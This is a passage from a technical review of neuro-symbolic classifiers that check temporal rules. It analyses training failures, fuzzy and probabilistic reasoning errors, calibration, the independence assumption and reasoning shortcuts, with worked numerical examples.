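The conference paper used five epochs of this pre-training. The longer paper used one, as did Lorello and colleagues in their study of spectrograms. For task 5, an epoch covers about 19,000 labelled digits (320 sequences of about 15 steps, with four images per step). The conference experiments also replaced each image with a new one of the same class in every epoch, so the network saw far more labelled digits than the sequences contain.

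To label recordings of a real machine, an engineer would have to find out which state each device was in at each step. Distant supervision is supposed to make this unnecessary. A small labelled sample might be enough, but none of the three papers varied the amount of labelled data.

The perception modules tested by Manginas and colleagues and in *Time to Reason* did learn from verdicts alone, but their rules refer directly to what an image shows and require no arithmetic on several images. With four classes, even an untrained module gives "this image shows class A" a probability of about 0.25, which is a much better starting point than 0.067 or 0.0001. This higher starting probability probably explains part of the difference, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

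The severity of a cold start also depends on the rule. Lorello and colleagues contrast adding two handwritten digits, which is relatively easy to learn from the sum alone, with "exclusive or", where the network sees two images of 0 or 1 and the label says whether they differ. The second task looks simpler but is much harder to train. They point out that swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 gives the same labels. There is also a problem with the gradient. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities that each image shows a 1, the probability that the images differ is

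*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*,

and its slope with respect to *a* is 1 − 2*b*. At *b* = 0.5 the slope is zero, so a completely undecided network gets no signal and training stalls. In addition, a sum of 0 can only mean two zeros, so some examples identify their digits from the start.

### How often does training still fail?

Pre-training did not remove all the failures. The conference paper's test of both kinds of rules on task 3 was unstable. Three runs recognised an average of 43 percent of the digits, but the run that got 91 percent of the verdicts right recognised 96 percent. If that run was one of the three, the other two averaged only about 17 percent, not much better than guessing.

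The longer paper's averages for task 5 also combine successful and failed runs. With Scallop and the automaton, the classifier recognised 40 percent of the digits, with a standard deviation of 51 points. If one run succeeded and two failed equally badly, a mean *m* and standard deviation *s* imply

successful run = *m* + 2*s*/√3, failed runs = *m* − *s*/√3.

By this calculation, the successful run classified 99 percent of the digits correctly and each failed run 11 percent, which is almost exactly the rate of guessing. The same calculation for the verdicts, which have a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 17 points, gives 80 percent for the successful run and 50 percent for each failed one. The purely neural classifier also scored 80 percent on this task, so on short sequences failed training may explain the whole 20-point gap between it and the classifier with both kinds of rules.

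Poor digit recognition cannot explain the deficit on long sequences, where the same combination of modules recognised 99 percent of the digits but got only 54 percent of the verdicts right.

The training settings are one likely cause of the failures on task 5. In the conference paper, Scallop with a fuzzy automaton recognised 98 percent of the digits on this task, with almost no variation between runs. For the longer paper, Lorello and colleagues raised the main learning rate tenfold and shortened pre-training from five epochs to one. They also list no limit on the size of the gradients, whereas the conference experiments had one. Any of these changes could have destabilised training. The conference paper also covered more variants, so its best result may be due to chance.

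The higher learning rate had helped the purely neural classifier, so a setting that suits neural modules may not suit written rules. A fair comparison would require tuning the learning rate separately for each combination.

In the conference paper, the performance of classifiers with a written automaton varied widely across settings, especially when the constraint module was neural. Classifiers with a neural temporal module varied much less, although many were consistently poor. Random starting values usually made little difference within a given setting, except on task 3. A developer whose classifier fails to train should therefore probably change the settings before trying more random starts.

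### Leaving out the failures

In the longer paper, Lorello and colleagues discard any run with infinite or invalid gradients before averaging the results. Suppose 40 of 100 training runs diverge and the other 60 each produce a classifier with 95 percent accuracy. The reported average would be 95 percent, but a developer who trains once would have a 60 percent chance of getting such a classifier.

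Discarding failed runs is defensible, because nobody would install a classifier whose training ended in invalid numbers, and a developer can start again. Restarting also takes little time at this scale. The longer paper's experiments, about 4,000 in all, took roughly 160 days of computing on gaming laptops, or about an hour each. The average after discarding is therefore a fair estimate of a classifier's accuracy once training has succeeded, but it does not measure how reliable the training method is.

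Leaving out the failed runs also biases the comparison between classifiers, because it improves the apparent results of combinations with written rules, which lost more runs, more than those of purely neural ones. The results tables omit the number of surviving runs, which was sometimes only one. The researchers then chose the best setting in each group by its validation score. A score from a single run varies about 1.7 times as much as an average of three, so a setting with one surviving run is more likely to be chosen by luck. Even if all three runs survived, the divergence rate could still be as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

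Some of the improvement on task 3, from 63 percent in the conference paper to 95 percent in the longer one, may come from the longer paper's rule of discarding runs with invalid gradients. The conference average includes the failed runs. If those runs had produced invalid gradients, the rule would have removed them and left an average of 91 percent.

Discarding runs also misses some failures. The failed runs on task 5 apparently produced valid numbers and stayed in the average. Such a collapse is easy to notice on a balanced test set, where accuracy falls to 50 percent, but it can go unnoticed where breaches are rare. Engineers who retrain a monitor whenever they replace a sensor run this risk, but they could guard against it by checking the perception module on a few labelled inputs after retraining.

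### Which part of the design is to blame?

Scallop's use of only the most probable proof is one of several possible causes besides the cold start and the training settings. Lorello and colleagues tested it directly in classifiers with both kinds of rules by comparing Scallop with ProbLog, which uses all proofs. Their results suggest that using only one proof slows training but doesn't explain the divergence. On tasks 1 to 4, Scallop needed 50 epochs to reach its best results, whereas ProbLog did about as well after 20. On tasks 5 and 6, only a few settings converged with either program. On the long version of task 5, ProbLog's performance collapsed, while Scallop still recognised the digits.

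Using only the best proof can also penalize a correct reading. In an example from the longer paper, the network gives one image a probability of 0.5 of being a 2 and another a probability of 0.8 of being a 1. The constraint is that the two numbers differ. Exact reasoning gives the constraint a probability of 0.97, but the best proof alone gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the constraint's label is "true", the loss is 0.92 instead of 0.03, so training keeps correcting a network that already nearly satisfies the constraint.

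#### Fuzzy operators

Training can also stall because some fuzzy operators give a poor training signal. Lorello and colleagues cite *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, by van Krieken and colleagues, as evidence that fuzzy logic is generally unsuitable for this kind of learning. For example, a condition might have to hold at all of 15 steps, with readings close to 0.9 at each.

| Semantics | Value of "holds at all 15 steps" | Steps that get a signal | Signal per step |
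|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.21 | 15 | 0.23 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the readings fall to 0.5, the product's signal per step drops to 0.00006. A logarithmic loss fixes this by dividing the signal by the whole formula's value, which raises the signal to 2. Changing the loss also accounted for most of FuzzyA's improvement in *Time to Reason*.

"If … then" rules can also train a safety monitor to miss alarms. Under product semantics, *p* → *q* has the value 1 − *p* + *pq*. In the two-device example, an untrained module gives both "A is in state 4" (*p*) and "B is in state 7" (*q*) a probability of 0.1. For a single step of a compliant recording, lowering *p* by 0.01 raises the rule's value by 0.009, but raising *q* by 0.01 raises it by only 0.001. Training on compliant recordings therefore mostly lowers *p*, the probability the network gives to the alarm.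 Recordings of breaches have the opposite effect, but they are usually rare. Exact probabilities have the same imbalance if the two readings are independent.

The LTLZinc experiments provide little evidence about whether fuzzy operators caused the failures in those experiments. Their "fuzzy" automaton computes "and" by multiplying and "or" by adding, so it avoids the missing gradients of the Gödel and Łukasiewicz versions. When the researchers replaced the perception module with a source of known labels, the fuzzy and probabilistic automata gave almost identical results. The evidence against fuzzy operators comes from simpler classifiers, such as the Gödel version of ∂LTLf, which recognised one image in five.

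#### The cost of exact gradients

*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) proves that the training signal from a probabilistic rule, which depends on weighted model counting, is in general intractable even to estimate. It also proves that the estimation becomes tractable during training, and introduces WeightME, an estimator that needs only a constant number of samples for strong guarantees.

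The proofs cover propositional logic, except for rules written as a list of alternatives, each a set of facts that must all hold. Researchers have long had an efficient way to approximate the count for such rules. The equation in task 5 can be written in this form by listing its 670 solutions.

This kind of hardness probably did not cause the failures in LTLZinc. The largest constraint has only 10,000 combinations of digits, which a computer can check one by one, and training also failed with exact reasoning. The problem would be more serious for rules that connect dozens of sensors, or for a program that reasons about a whole sequence at once.

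#### Products over many steps

The probability of compliance is a sum of products with one factor per step, so it can become extremely small. At a cold start on task 5, each step at which the equation must hold multiplies it by 0.067 with exact reasoning, or by 0.0001 with a single proof. Neural network software usually stores numbers in 32 bits, which can represent positive numbers only down to about 10⁻⁴⁵. The probability would fall below that limit for a compliant recording of about 75 steps with exact reasoning, or about 23 steps with a single proof. The software then rounds the probability to zero, and the loss becomes infinite unless the programmer has guarded against it.

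That would produce the kind of invalid gradients that led Lorello and colleagues to discard runs, but they do not report whether it happened. Pre-training makes it much less likely, since 0.66⁵⁰ is still about 10⁻⁹.

### What the remedies achieved

The usual way to keep such tiny numbers from rounding to zero is to store their logarithms, which turns products into sums. The conference paper tested the automaton with ordinary probabilities and with logarithms. For classifiers with both kinds of rules, ordinary probabilities gave the best result on five tasks, and logarithms did so only on task 3, where training was unstable anyway. Logarithms can't replace pre-training because they don't add information to an uninformative signal.

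*Temperature scaling* makes a module's outputs less extreme. For a probability *p* and a temperature *T*, which the classifier learns, the new probability is

σ( ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) / *T* ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With *T* = 2, the cold-start probability of 0.067 rises to 0.21, and the 0.0001 from a single proof rises to 0.01. Values above 0.5 fall toward 0.5 without crossing it, so the more likely answer stays the same. The selection procedure often chose variants with temperature scaling, but Lorello and colleagues found only a small improvement. The cold-start example would suggest this, since a less confident prediction that the equation fails still contains no information about the images.

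Labels on the constraints and automaton states should help more, because training can then correct an error at step 3 directly, without relying on a signal passed back from the final verdict. All the main experiments in the two LTLZinc papers used such labels, so the papers do not show how much worse training would be without them. Labels alone were not enough in the spectrogram study, where Lorello and colleagues still had difficulty training the automaton module with labels at every stage.

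Another option is a *curriculum*, which presents easy examples before hard ones, such as short sequences before long ones. Neither LTLZinc paper tested this for sequence classification. The order of examples can also do harm. Lorello and colleagues describe a version of the addition task in which the network trains on all pairs of even digits before any pair of odd ones, and never on a mixed pair. This training makes the network much more likely to assign the digits wrong meanings that still give the right sums.

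A more fundamental change would merge the constraint and temporal modules into a single reasoner that computes the automaton's transitions directly from the symbols. This would remove an error in the current design, where the automaton treats two constraints as independent even if they concern the same images. The cold start would remain, because the merged reasoner would still depend on an untrained perception module. Lorello and colleagues expect the merged reasoner to be harder to scale and train, and left it for future work.

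Developers can also avoid joint training. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) discusses prompting a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to name the symbols. A written program then uses those symbols to compute the answer. This avoids a cold start because the perception module needs no further training.

But this approach did much worse than a jointly trained system on a leaf classification task. According to the paper, the trained system's advantage came partly from reporting features that did not appear to be in the picture but led the program to the right answer. A foundation model may also help little with unusual inputs, such as the sounds of one particular machine. When it does recognise the symbols, it could supply labels for pre-training, but the LTLZinc studies did not test this.

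## How do small errors and doubts grow on the way to the verdict?

A trained classifier can read every symbol in a recording correctly and still give the wrong verdict. Take the rule □*p*, which requires *p* to hold at every step, and a compliant recording of 20 steps. At each step, the perception module gives *p* a probability of 0.95. The automaton multiplies these values, so the probability of compliance is

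0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

This is below one half, so the classifier rejects the recording. It accepts shorter recordings with the same readings, and the verdict changes at 14 steps.

| Confidence at each step | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest compliant recording that the classifier rejects | 7 | 14 | 28 | 69 | 693 |

Whether the rejection is a mistake depends on how often the readings are right. If the module is calibrated, one reading in twenty is wrong. If errors at different steps are also independent, only 36 percent of recordings with such readings comply, so the classifier's low confidence in them is justified. If the module is underconfident and almost never wrong, the automaton compounds small, unfounded doubts into a false alarm. Errors can also occur together, for instance when a faulty microphone spoils whole recordings. The chance that all 20 readings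 are right could then be as high as 95 percent.

Under other rules, doubt makes the classifier accept too much. If *p* is false at all 20 steps but the module gives it a probability of 0.05 at each one, the rule ◇*p* ("eventually *p*") gets a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The rule for the two devices has the same weakness. Suppose A enters state 4 once and B never responds, but B's sound is similar enough to state 7 that the module gives state 7 a probability of 0.05 at every step. Each step then moves 5 percent of the probability in "pending" to "clear". After 14 steps, the classifier rates the alarm as more likely answered than not.

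### Experiments with artificial perception

Lorello and colleagues studied this effect in their conference paper by replacing the perception module with programs that distort the correct labels. One program, here called the overconfident predictor, gives every label a confidence of 1 but replaces some labels with random ones (10 percent of them at a noise level of 0.1). The underconfident predictor always ranks the correct label first. At a noise level of 0.1, its confidence in that label varies randomly between 0.9 and 1, and the other labels share the rest.

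Lorello and colleagues ran 468 experiments on the six LTLZinc tasks, using noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and an error-free version for comparison. The rest of the classifier consisted of written rules, and Scallop kept one proof. Training could adjust only the temperatures, which make probabilities more or less extreme.

Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the noise when the predictor was overconfident. With the underconfident predictor, a little noise made hardly any difference, but more noise tended to lower accuracy more than it did with the overconfident one. On task 4, a noise level of 0.1 was enough to make the classifier no better than guessing. The published curves show accuracy for constraints, for automaton states and averaged over the stages, but not for the verdicts alone.

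The rule □*p* produces a similar pattern. At the three noise levels, the underconfident predictor's average confidence is 0.975, 0.95 and 0.9. Suppose every recording has 20 steps, half of the recordings comply, and each of the others breaks the rule at one step. If the overconfident predictor misreads a share of steps equal to the noise level, the percentages of correct verdicts are:

| Noise level | Overconfident predictor | Underconfident predictor |
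|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 50 |

The overconfident predictor's errors affect only some recordings, so accuracy falls gradually. The underconfident predictor lowers the probability of every compliant recording by a similar amount, so nearly all of them drop below one half at about the same noise level. In the LTLZinc tasks, the overconfident predictor reduces accuracy less than in this table, because many misread digits don't change whether the constraints hold.

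On task 4, each constraint combines three images. If each image is read with a confidence of 0.95, the best proof has a probability of only 0.95³ = 0.86, even when almost any misreading would also satisfy the constraint. The rule requires X, Y and Z all to differ at some step after the first, and X < Y + Z to hold at every step up to two steps before that. The next table gives the probability that each of two recordings complies with the rule, using the underconfident predictor's average confidence and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other nine labels.

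| Recording | Noise level | One proof | All proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant: eight steps of 2, 5, 5, then 6, 8, 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Violation: ten steps of 2, 5, 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.79 |

At a noise level of 0.05, both methods classify both recordings correctly. At 0.1, the classifier with one proof rejects both recordings and the one with all proofs accepts both, so each would score 50 percent on a balanced test set of such recordings. Exact reasoning here replaces a false alarm with a missed breach, which is usually worse in a safety monitor.

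Lorello and colleagues let the artificial predictors supply the constraints as well as the symbols. Noise then did less harm, which they found counterintuitive because they regard Scallop's reasoning as nearly exact. They suggest that uncertainty accumulates over several steps of reasoning. The example supports this, because if doubt enters once per constraint instead of once per image, the two recordings get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.31 at a noise level of 0.1, and both verdicts are correct.

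### Is it better to be confidently wrong?

Lorello and colleagues conclude that an "overconfidently-wrong" classifier can outperform a "reluctantly-correct" one on tasks that involve reasoning over time. They point out that this conflicts with a supposed advantage of neuro-symbolic systems, which is that the systems' confidence reflects their uncertainty.

The result is a reason for caution about stacked modules, but the noise level measures different things for the two predictors. At a noise level of 0.1, one predictor replaces 10 percent of the labels, while the other is always right but has an average doubt of 5 percent. Neither is calibrated, so the experiment does not show how a calibrated perception module would perform.

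A program could also reach the correct verdict every time from the underconfident predictor's output, by taking the most likely symbol at each step and running an ordinary automaton on the result. The errors arise because the later modules treat the predictor's low confidence as real uncertainty.

Rounding every reading in this way is risky when the doubt is genuine. Suppose a calibrated module gives a 5 percent chance of a dangerous condition at each of 20 steps, and the errors are independent. Rounding turns every reading into "no danger", although the chance that the condition occurred at least once is 64 percent. An engineer should find out how often the readings are right before deciding whether to round them. Lowering the acceptance threshold is also difficult if recordings vary in length. With a confidence of 0.95 at each step, a recording that fully complies with □*p* gets a probability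 of 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 50.

### When two constraints depend on the same images

Separate modules can also lose the connection between constraints. In the longer LTLZinc paper, Lorello and colleagues work through a step with three images, A, B and C. The most likely values of A are 2, 4 and 6, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. B is 1, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. There are two constraints:

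- *p*: A is twice B, or B is twice C. Given these readings, B cannot be twice C, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.
- *q*: A and B differ. They can be equal only if both are 4, so the probability is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97.

Suppose the automaton has a transition that requires both constraints to fail. That happens only if A and B are both 4, so the correct probability is 0.03. But the temporal module receives only the probabilities that each constraint holds, 0.41 and 0.97. It treats the constraints as independent and computes 0.59 × 0.03 = 0.0177.

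Keeping only the best proof causes a much larger error. The best proof of *p* has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, where the last factor is the most likely reading of C. The best proof of *q* has a probability of only 0.4, as in the previous section. The temporal module then computes 0.68 × 0.6 = 0.408 for "neither holds", almost 14 times the correct value. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

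| Combination | Correct | Separate modules, all proofs | Separate modules, one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* hold | 0.41 | 0.398 | 0.128 |
| Only *q* holds | 0.56 | 0.572 | 0.272 |
| Only *p* holds | 0 | 0.012 | 0.192 |
| Neither holds | 0.03 | 0.018 | 0.408 |

A best proof can only underestimate the probability that a constraint holds, so it overestimates the probability that the constraint fails. This happens even when no dependence is lost. For example, the paper's third constraint concerns only C, so it is independent of *q*. Exact reasoning gives a probability of 0.0255 that *q* fails and the third constraint holds, while the best proofs give 0.48.

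The error from lost dependence seems small by comparison, but it can build up over many steps. With all proofs included, the separate modules give a probability of 0.012 to an impossible case, in which A is both twice B and equal to B. If that case led to a permanent rejecting state, 50 such steps would put 46 percent of the probability there.

Training can hide much of the error from using only the best proof, because that proof gives nearly the exact result when the network is almost certain of every symbol. On short sequences in task 4, the classifier with both kinds of rules got almost as many verdicts right with one proof as with all proofs. On long sequences, using all proofs raised its constraint accuracy from 80 to 89 percent, measured over thousands of labelled steps.

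### The dispute over independent symbols

Most neuro-symbolic classifiers also assume that the symbols are independent of each other once the network has processed the input. For symbols w₁ to wₙ and an input x, this means

P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × … × P(wₙ | x).

A network with independent outputs needs only *n* of them for *n* yes-or-no symbols, instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. But it can't represent some kinds of doubt. Suppose a single microphone records two devices and picks up the sounds of states 4 and 7, but the recording doesn't show which device made which sound. Either A is in state 4 and B is in state 7, or the other way round. Neither case leaves an alarm unanswered. The network can only give each device a probability of 0.5 for each state, which implies a 25 percent chance that A is in state 4 and B is not in state 7.

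van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that the assumption also makes networks overconfident. Their example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. With independent outputs, the rule's probability is

1 − P(red) × P(green),

which reaches 1 only if the network is certain that one of the lights is off. Training on the rule therefore pushes the network towards such certainty, even if the image gives no reason for it. They prove a general version: an independent network satisfies a rule with certainty only if it fixes enough symbols at exactly true or false to guarantee the rule. They also prove that this usually makes the loss harder to minimise.

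Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the bias comes from training only on examples that satisfy the rule. They built the traffic light from handwritten digits, with a 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off, and included violations, in which both digits were 1, in the training data. Two networks with independent outputs did not show the bias. A single network with one output for each of the four combinations showed a related bias. When the input satisfied the rule, this network gave most of the probability to the same permitted combination, whichever of the three the images showed. Dropping the independence assumption therefore does not guarantee that a network will be uncertain when it should be.

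van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answer that this test was too easy, because its labels are enough to identify the digits. They used the "exclusive or" task instead, where swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 leaves the labels unchanged. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, but 11 had swapped the digits, and they were highly confident in their readings. An independent network cannot express the doubt that would be appropriate. If it gave each digit a probability of 0.5, each of the four combinations would get 0.25, and it could no longer predict the label.

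A network with four outputs learned to give 0.5 to each of the two possible readings, but it needed a special loss that favours equal probabilities for all combinations consistent with the label. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that more flexible networks also drift towards unjustified certainty without such a loss, and that independent outputs can represent the truth when the input fully determines every symbol. Independent outputs often cannot represent the truth when something blocks part of a camera's view.

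*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (November 2026) treats independence as the model designer's choice. The paper notes that DeepProbLog's basic facts are independent, but that its rules can connect symbols through a shared cause. In the microphone example, a programmer could add one random fact for "the sounds are swapped" and derive both devices' states from it. Van Krieken and colleagues had already made much the same point, adding that benchmark tests with fixed programs leave out such additions.

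The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Sequence classifiers usually train on both compliant and non-compliant recordings, which addresses the objection by Faronius and Dos Martires. But if a rule is never broken in reality, like the one for the traffic light, there are no real violations to train on. The assumption is also riskier when only the verdicts have labels, because several readings of the symbols may fit the data. The main LTLZinc experiments use clear images and labels at every stage, so the assumption probably matters more there for the constraints than for the symbols.

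### What calibration can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling could in principle correct the low probability of compliance for the 20-step recording from the start of this section. A temperature of 0.5 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.997, which raises the probability of compliance from 0.36 to 0.95. This correction is right if the module is almost never wrong, but it makes the classifier overconfident if 5 percent of the module's readings are wrong.

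In the experiments with artificial predictors, trainable temperatures did not prevent the collapse. Lorello and colleagues report that accuracy stayed nearly flat during training and infer that the temperatures quickly reached their best values. But accuracy would also have stayed flat if the temperatures had barely moved, which is possible given the low learning rate. Trainable temperatures could hardly have helped with the overconfident predictor's symbols, because a confidence of exactly 1 stays at 1 at any temperature.

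Temperature scaling cannot undo the single-proof error either. It never moves a probability across one half, so the constraint "A and B differ", whose best proof has probability 0.4, still counts as more likely false than true. It also cannot restore lost dependence. In the same example, no pair of separate probabilities for *p* and *q* can match all four correct values in the table. Lorello and colleagues rely on temperature scaling and labels at the intermediate stages to reduce both errors.

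Training the perception module together with the rules can also reduce unfounded doubt, because the loss falls when correct readings become more confident. Under □*p*, a compliant recording of 200 steps needs an average confidence above 99.65 percent to pass. *Time to Reason* uses different rules, and on those NeSyA's verdicts stayed accurate even at 200 steps. With eight image classes, NeSyA trailed ∂LTLf by a statistically significant margin from 60 steps onward. Accumulated doubt alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because ∂LTLf with product semantics also multiplies values across the steps.

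## Can a classifier obey every rule and still misread what it sees?

A classifier can satisfy every rule and label every training recording correctly even when its perception module misidentifies the symbols in the input. Such a misreading is called a *reasoning shortcut*. A network can assign as much confidence to a wrong reading as to a correct one, so low confidence may not reveal the error.

The smallest example is the "exclusive or" task, where the label records whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still predicts every label correctly, so more examples of the same kind cannot correct it. According to Lorello and colleagues, a network trained only on the labels is equally likely to learn the correct reading or the swapped one.

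Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, call a classifier *output correct* on an input if its verdict is right, and *symbol correct* if the symbols it passes to the rules are the true ones. If the rules are correct, a classifier that is symbol correct is also output correct, but it can reach the right verdict from wrong symbols. For some rules, including "exclusive or", training on verdict labels alone cannot ensure symbol correctness, whatever the network or the amount of data. This result assumes that training has no other information about the symbols. The short pre-training on labelled images that Lorello and colleagues used to counter divergence would supply some.

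### Red lights and pedestrians

The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", from the driving example in the first section, has the same weakness. A network can confuse pedestrians with red lights without making any training errors, even if the training data contain every combination of the two. An ambulance that uses the same network and is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving towards them.

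*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) looked for such errors in BDD-OIA, a dataset of single frames from real driving videos. The dataset has about 16,000 frames for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,500 for testing, according to *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and for 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as "red light" and "road clear". Written rules derive the actions from the symbols and exclude contradictions, such as stopping and moving forward at once.

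The team used DeepProbLog, which guarantees that the output follows the rules, and trained it with and without the symbol labels. The table shows F1 scores averaged over ten runs. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of detections that are right) and recall *R* (the share of true cases found) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Classifier | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
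| The same with an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog, action and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| The same with an entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Symbols learned first from labels, rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC, a neural model without written rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

For some actions, the network trained without symbol labels gave nearly every frame the same combination of symbols. An engineer who used those symbols to explain a classification would get the same explanation nearly every time. The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all symbol values about equally often. A developer who chose by action score alone would pick one of the first two versions, which have the worst symbols.

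Shortcuts explain only part of the low symbol score. Even when trained with symbol labels, no version scored much above 60, so much of the shortfall must come from objects that are hard to recognise and from faulty labels. For left turns, the labels in many frames wrongly mark the relevant symbols as absent. The gap of about 20 points between training with and without symbol labels is a better guide to the damage from shortcuts.

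### Counting the readings that fit

The same study shows how to count shortcuts. A *remapping* α assigns to each true combination of symbols *g* the combination α(*g*) that the network reads. The remapping fits the training data if the rule gives the same verdict for both. The correct reading is one of the remappings that fit, so

shortcuts = (number of α with rule(α(*g*)) = rule(*g*) for every *g* in the training data) − 1.

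If *M* combinations produce the same label, the network can map each one to any of the *M* and still give the correct label, which allows *M*ᴹ remappings. In the "exclusive or" task, two combinations mean "same" and two mean "different", so 2² × 2² = 16 remappings give the correct labels. One is the intended mapping and the other 15 are shortcuts. Under the stop rule, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1 × 3³ = 27 such remappings, of which 26 are shortcuts.

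The count depends on the rule, the training data, the labels and other training goals, and the network's design. The next table applies the formula to both tasks, changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Exclusive or | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations in the data, verdict labels only | 15 | 26 |
| No example of two 1s, or of a pedestrian with a red light | 31 | 35 |
| Symbol labels for one combination (two 0s, or a pedestrian alone) | 7 | 8 |
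| Network must also reconstruct the image from its symbols | 3 | 5 |
| Second task on the same inputs (sum of the digits, or the emergency rule) | 3 | 3 |
| Network reads each symbol from a separate part of the image | 1 | 0 |

Reconstruction prevents the network from merging two combinations, but the network can still swap them. With the emergency rule added, the three remaining shortcuts affect only the traffic light in frames that also contain a pedestrian, and the network must always recognise the pedestrian. Reading each part of the scene separately works best here, but someone or something must first divide the scene into the right parts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, the later overview by Marconato and colleagues, notes that this takes marked-up images or an object detector, which can introduce errors.

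The number is much larger for the two devices, where each time A is in state 4, B must be in state 7 then or later. If one network reads both devices, every verdict is right as long as the network recognises states 4 and 7 and never mistakes another state for either. It can read each of the other eight states as any of those eight, so 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, readings fit the rule. All but one are shortcuts, and they are harmless until someone adds a rule about another state.

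Gaps in the data can make a shortcut dangerous under the original rule. Suppose B's valve passes through state 6 on its way to state 7, and state 7 always follows in the training recordings. A network that misclassifies state 6 as state 7 then gets every training verdict right. If the valve later sticks in state 6, the monitor will close an alarm that nobody has answered.

The formula counts possible confusions but doesn't measure how likely they are. The possible one-to-one confusions are the same for fuzzy and probabilistic classifiers, because both apply the same rule when the network's symbol predictions are certain. Training can still make some readings more likely than others.

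Many shortcuts arise from symmetries in the rules. Exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light", for instance, leaves the stop rule unchanged. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that checking every such swap is not enough to rule out these symmetries, because a longer cycle of replacements can leave the rules unchanged even when no swap does. In rock, paper, scissors, swapping any two symbols changes who wins, but replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock leaves every result the same. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when symmetries account for all the alternative readings. They cannot account for a reading that merges two symbols into one, because a symmetry must be reversible and a merge is not.

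### What time adds and removes

Lorello and colleagues argue that every step of a sequence can add shortcuts. Suppose two lamps must differ at step 1 and two valves must differ at step 2, with a separate network for each kind of device. The lamp network can swap "on" and "off", and the valve network can swap "open" and "closed", so four readings satisfy the constraints instead of two. The number of readings multiplies this way only if the constraints share no symbols. Most of these classifiers use one perception module to read the same kind of image at every step, so a swap at one step also occurs at all the others.

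How much a classifier can misread without breaking a rule also depends on the constraint. "All different" stays true under any renaming of the symbols, while a comparison such as "X is less than Y" stays true under far fewer. The main LTLZinc experiments had labels at every stage, so they do not measure how much the temporal dimension adds.

A single lamp can show both effects. If the verdict on one image is "the lamp is on", no shortcut exists. If the verdict on two images is "the lamp changes", the task becomes an "exclusive or" over time, and one shortcut appears. Requiring the lamp to be on at the end removes that shortcut.

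| True recording | With "on" and "off" swapped | Lamp changes: true / swapped | Lamp changes and ends on: true / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | on, on | no / no | no / no |
| off, on | on, off | yes / yes | **yes / no** |
| on, off | off, on | yes / yes | **no / yes** |
| on, on | off, off | no / no | no / no |

The second rule exposes the swap only if the training data include at least one of the two middle recordings. A temporal rule can therefore help identify the symbols if it treats them differently, for example by requiring one before the other, and if the training data include recordings that test that difference.

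*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) studies agents that learn tasks from temporal rules, and presents an algorithm for finding the shortcuts a rule allows. In one task, the agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it goes to a door, so it can swap the names of the pickaxe and the gem without affecting its performance. Marconato and colleagues report that the algorithm is more than a thousand times faster than trying every remapping, and that it found extremely many shortcuts in commonly used formulas. These shortcuts only rename symbols, so they do no harm until the agent gets a new task that treats the swapped symbols differently.

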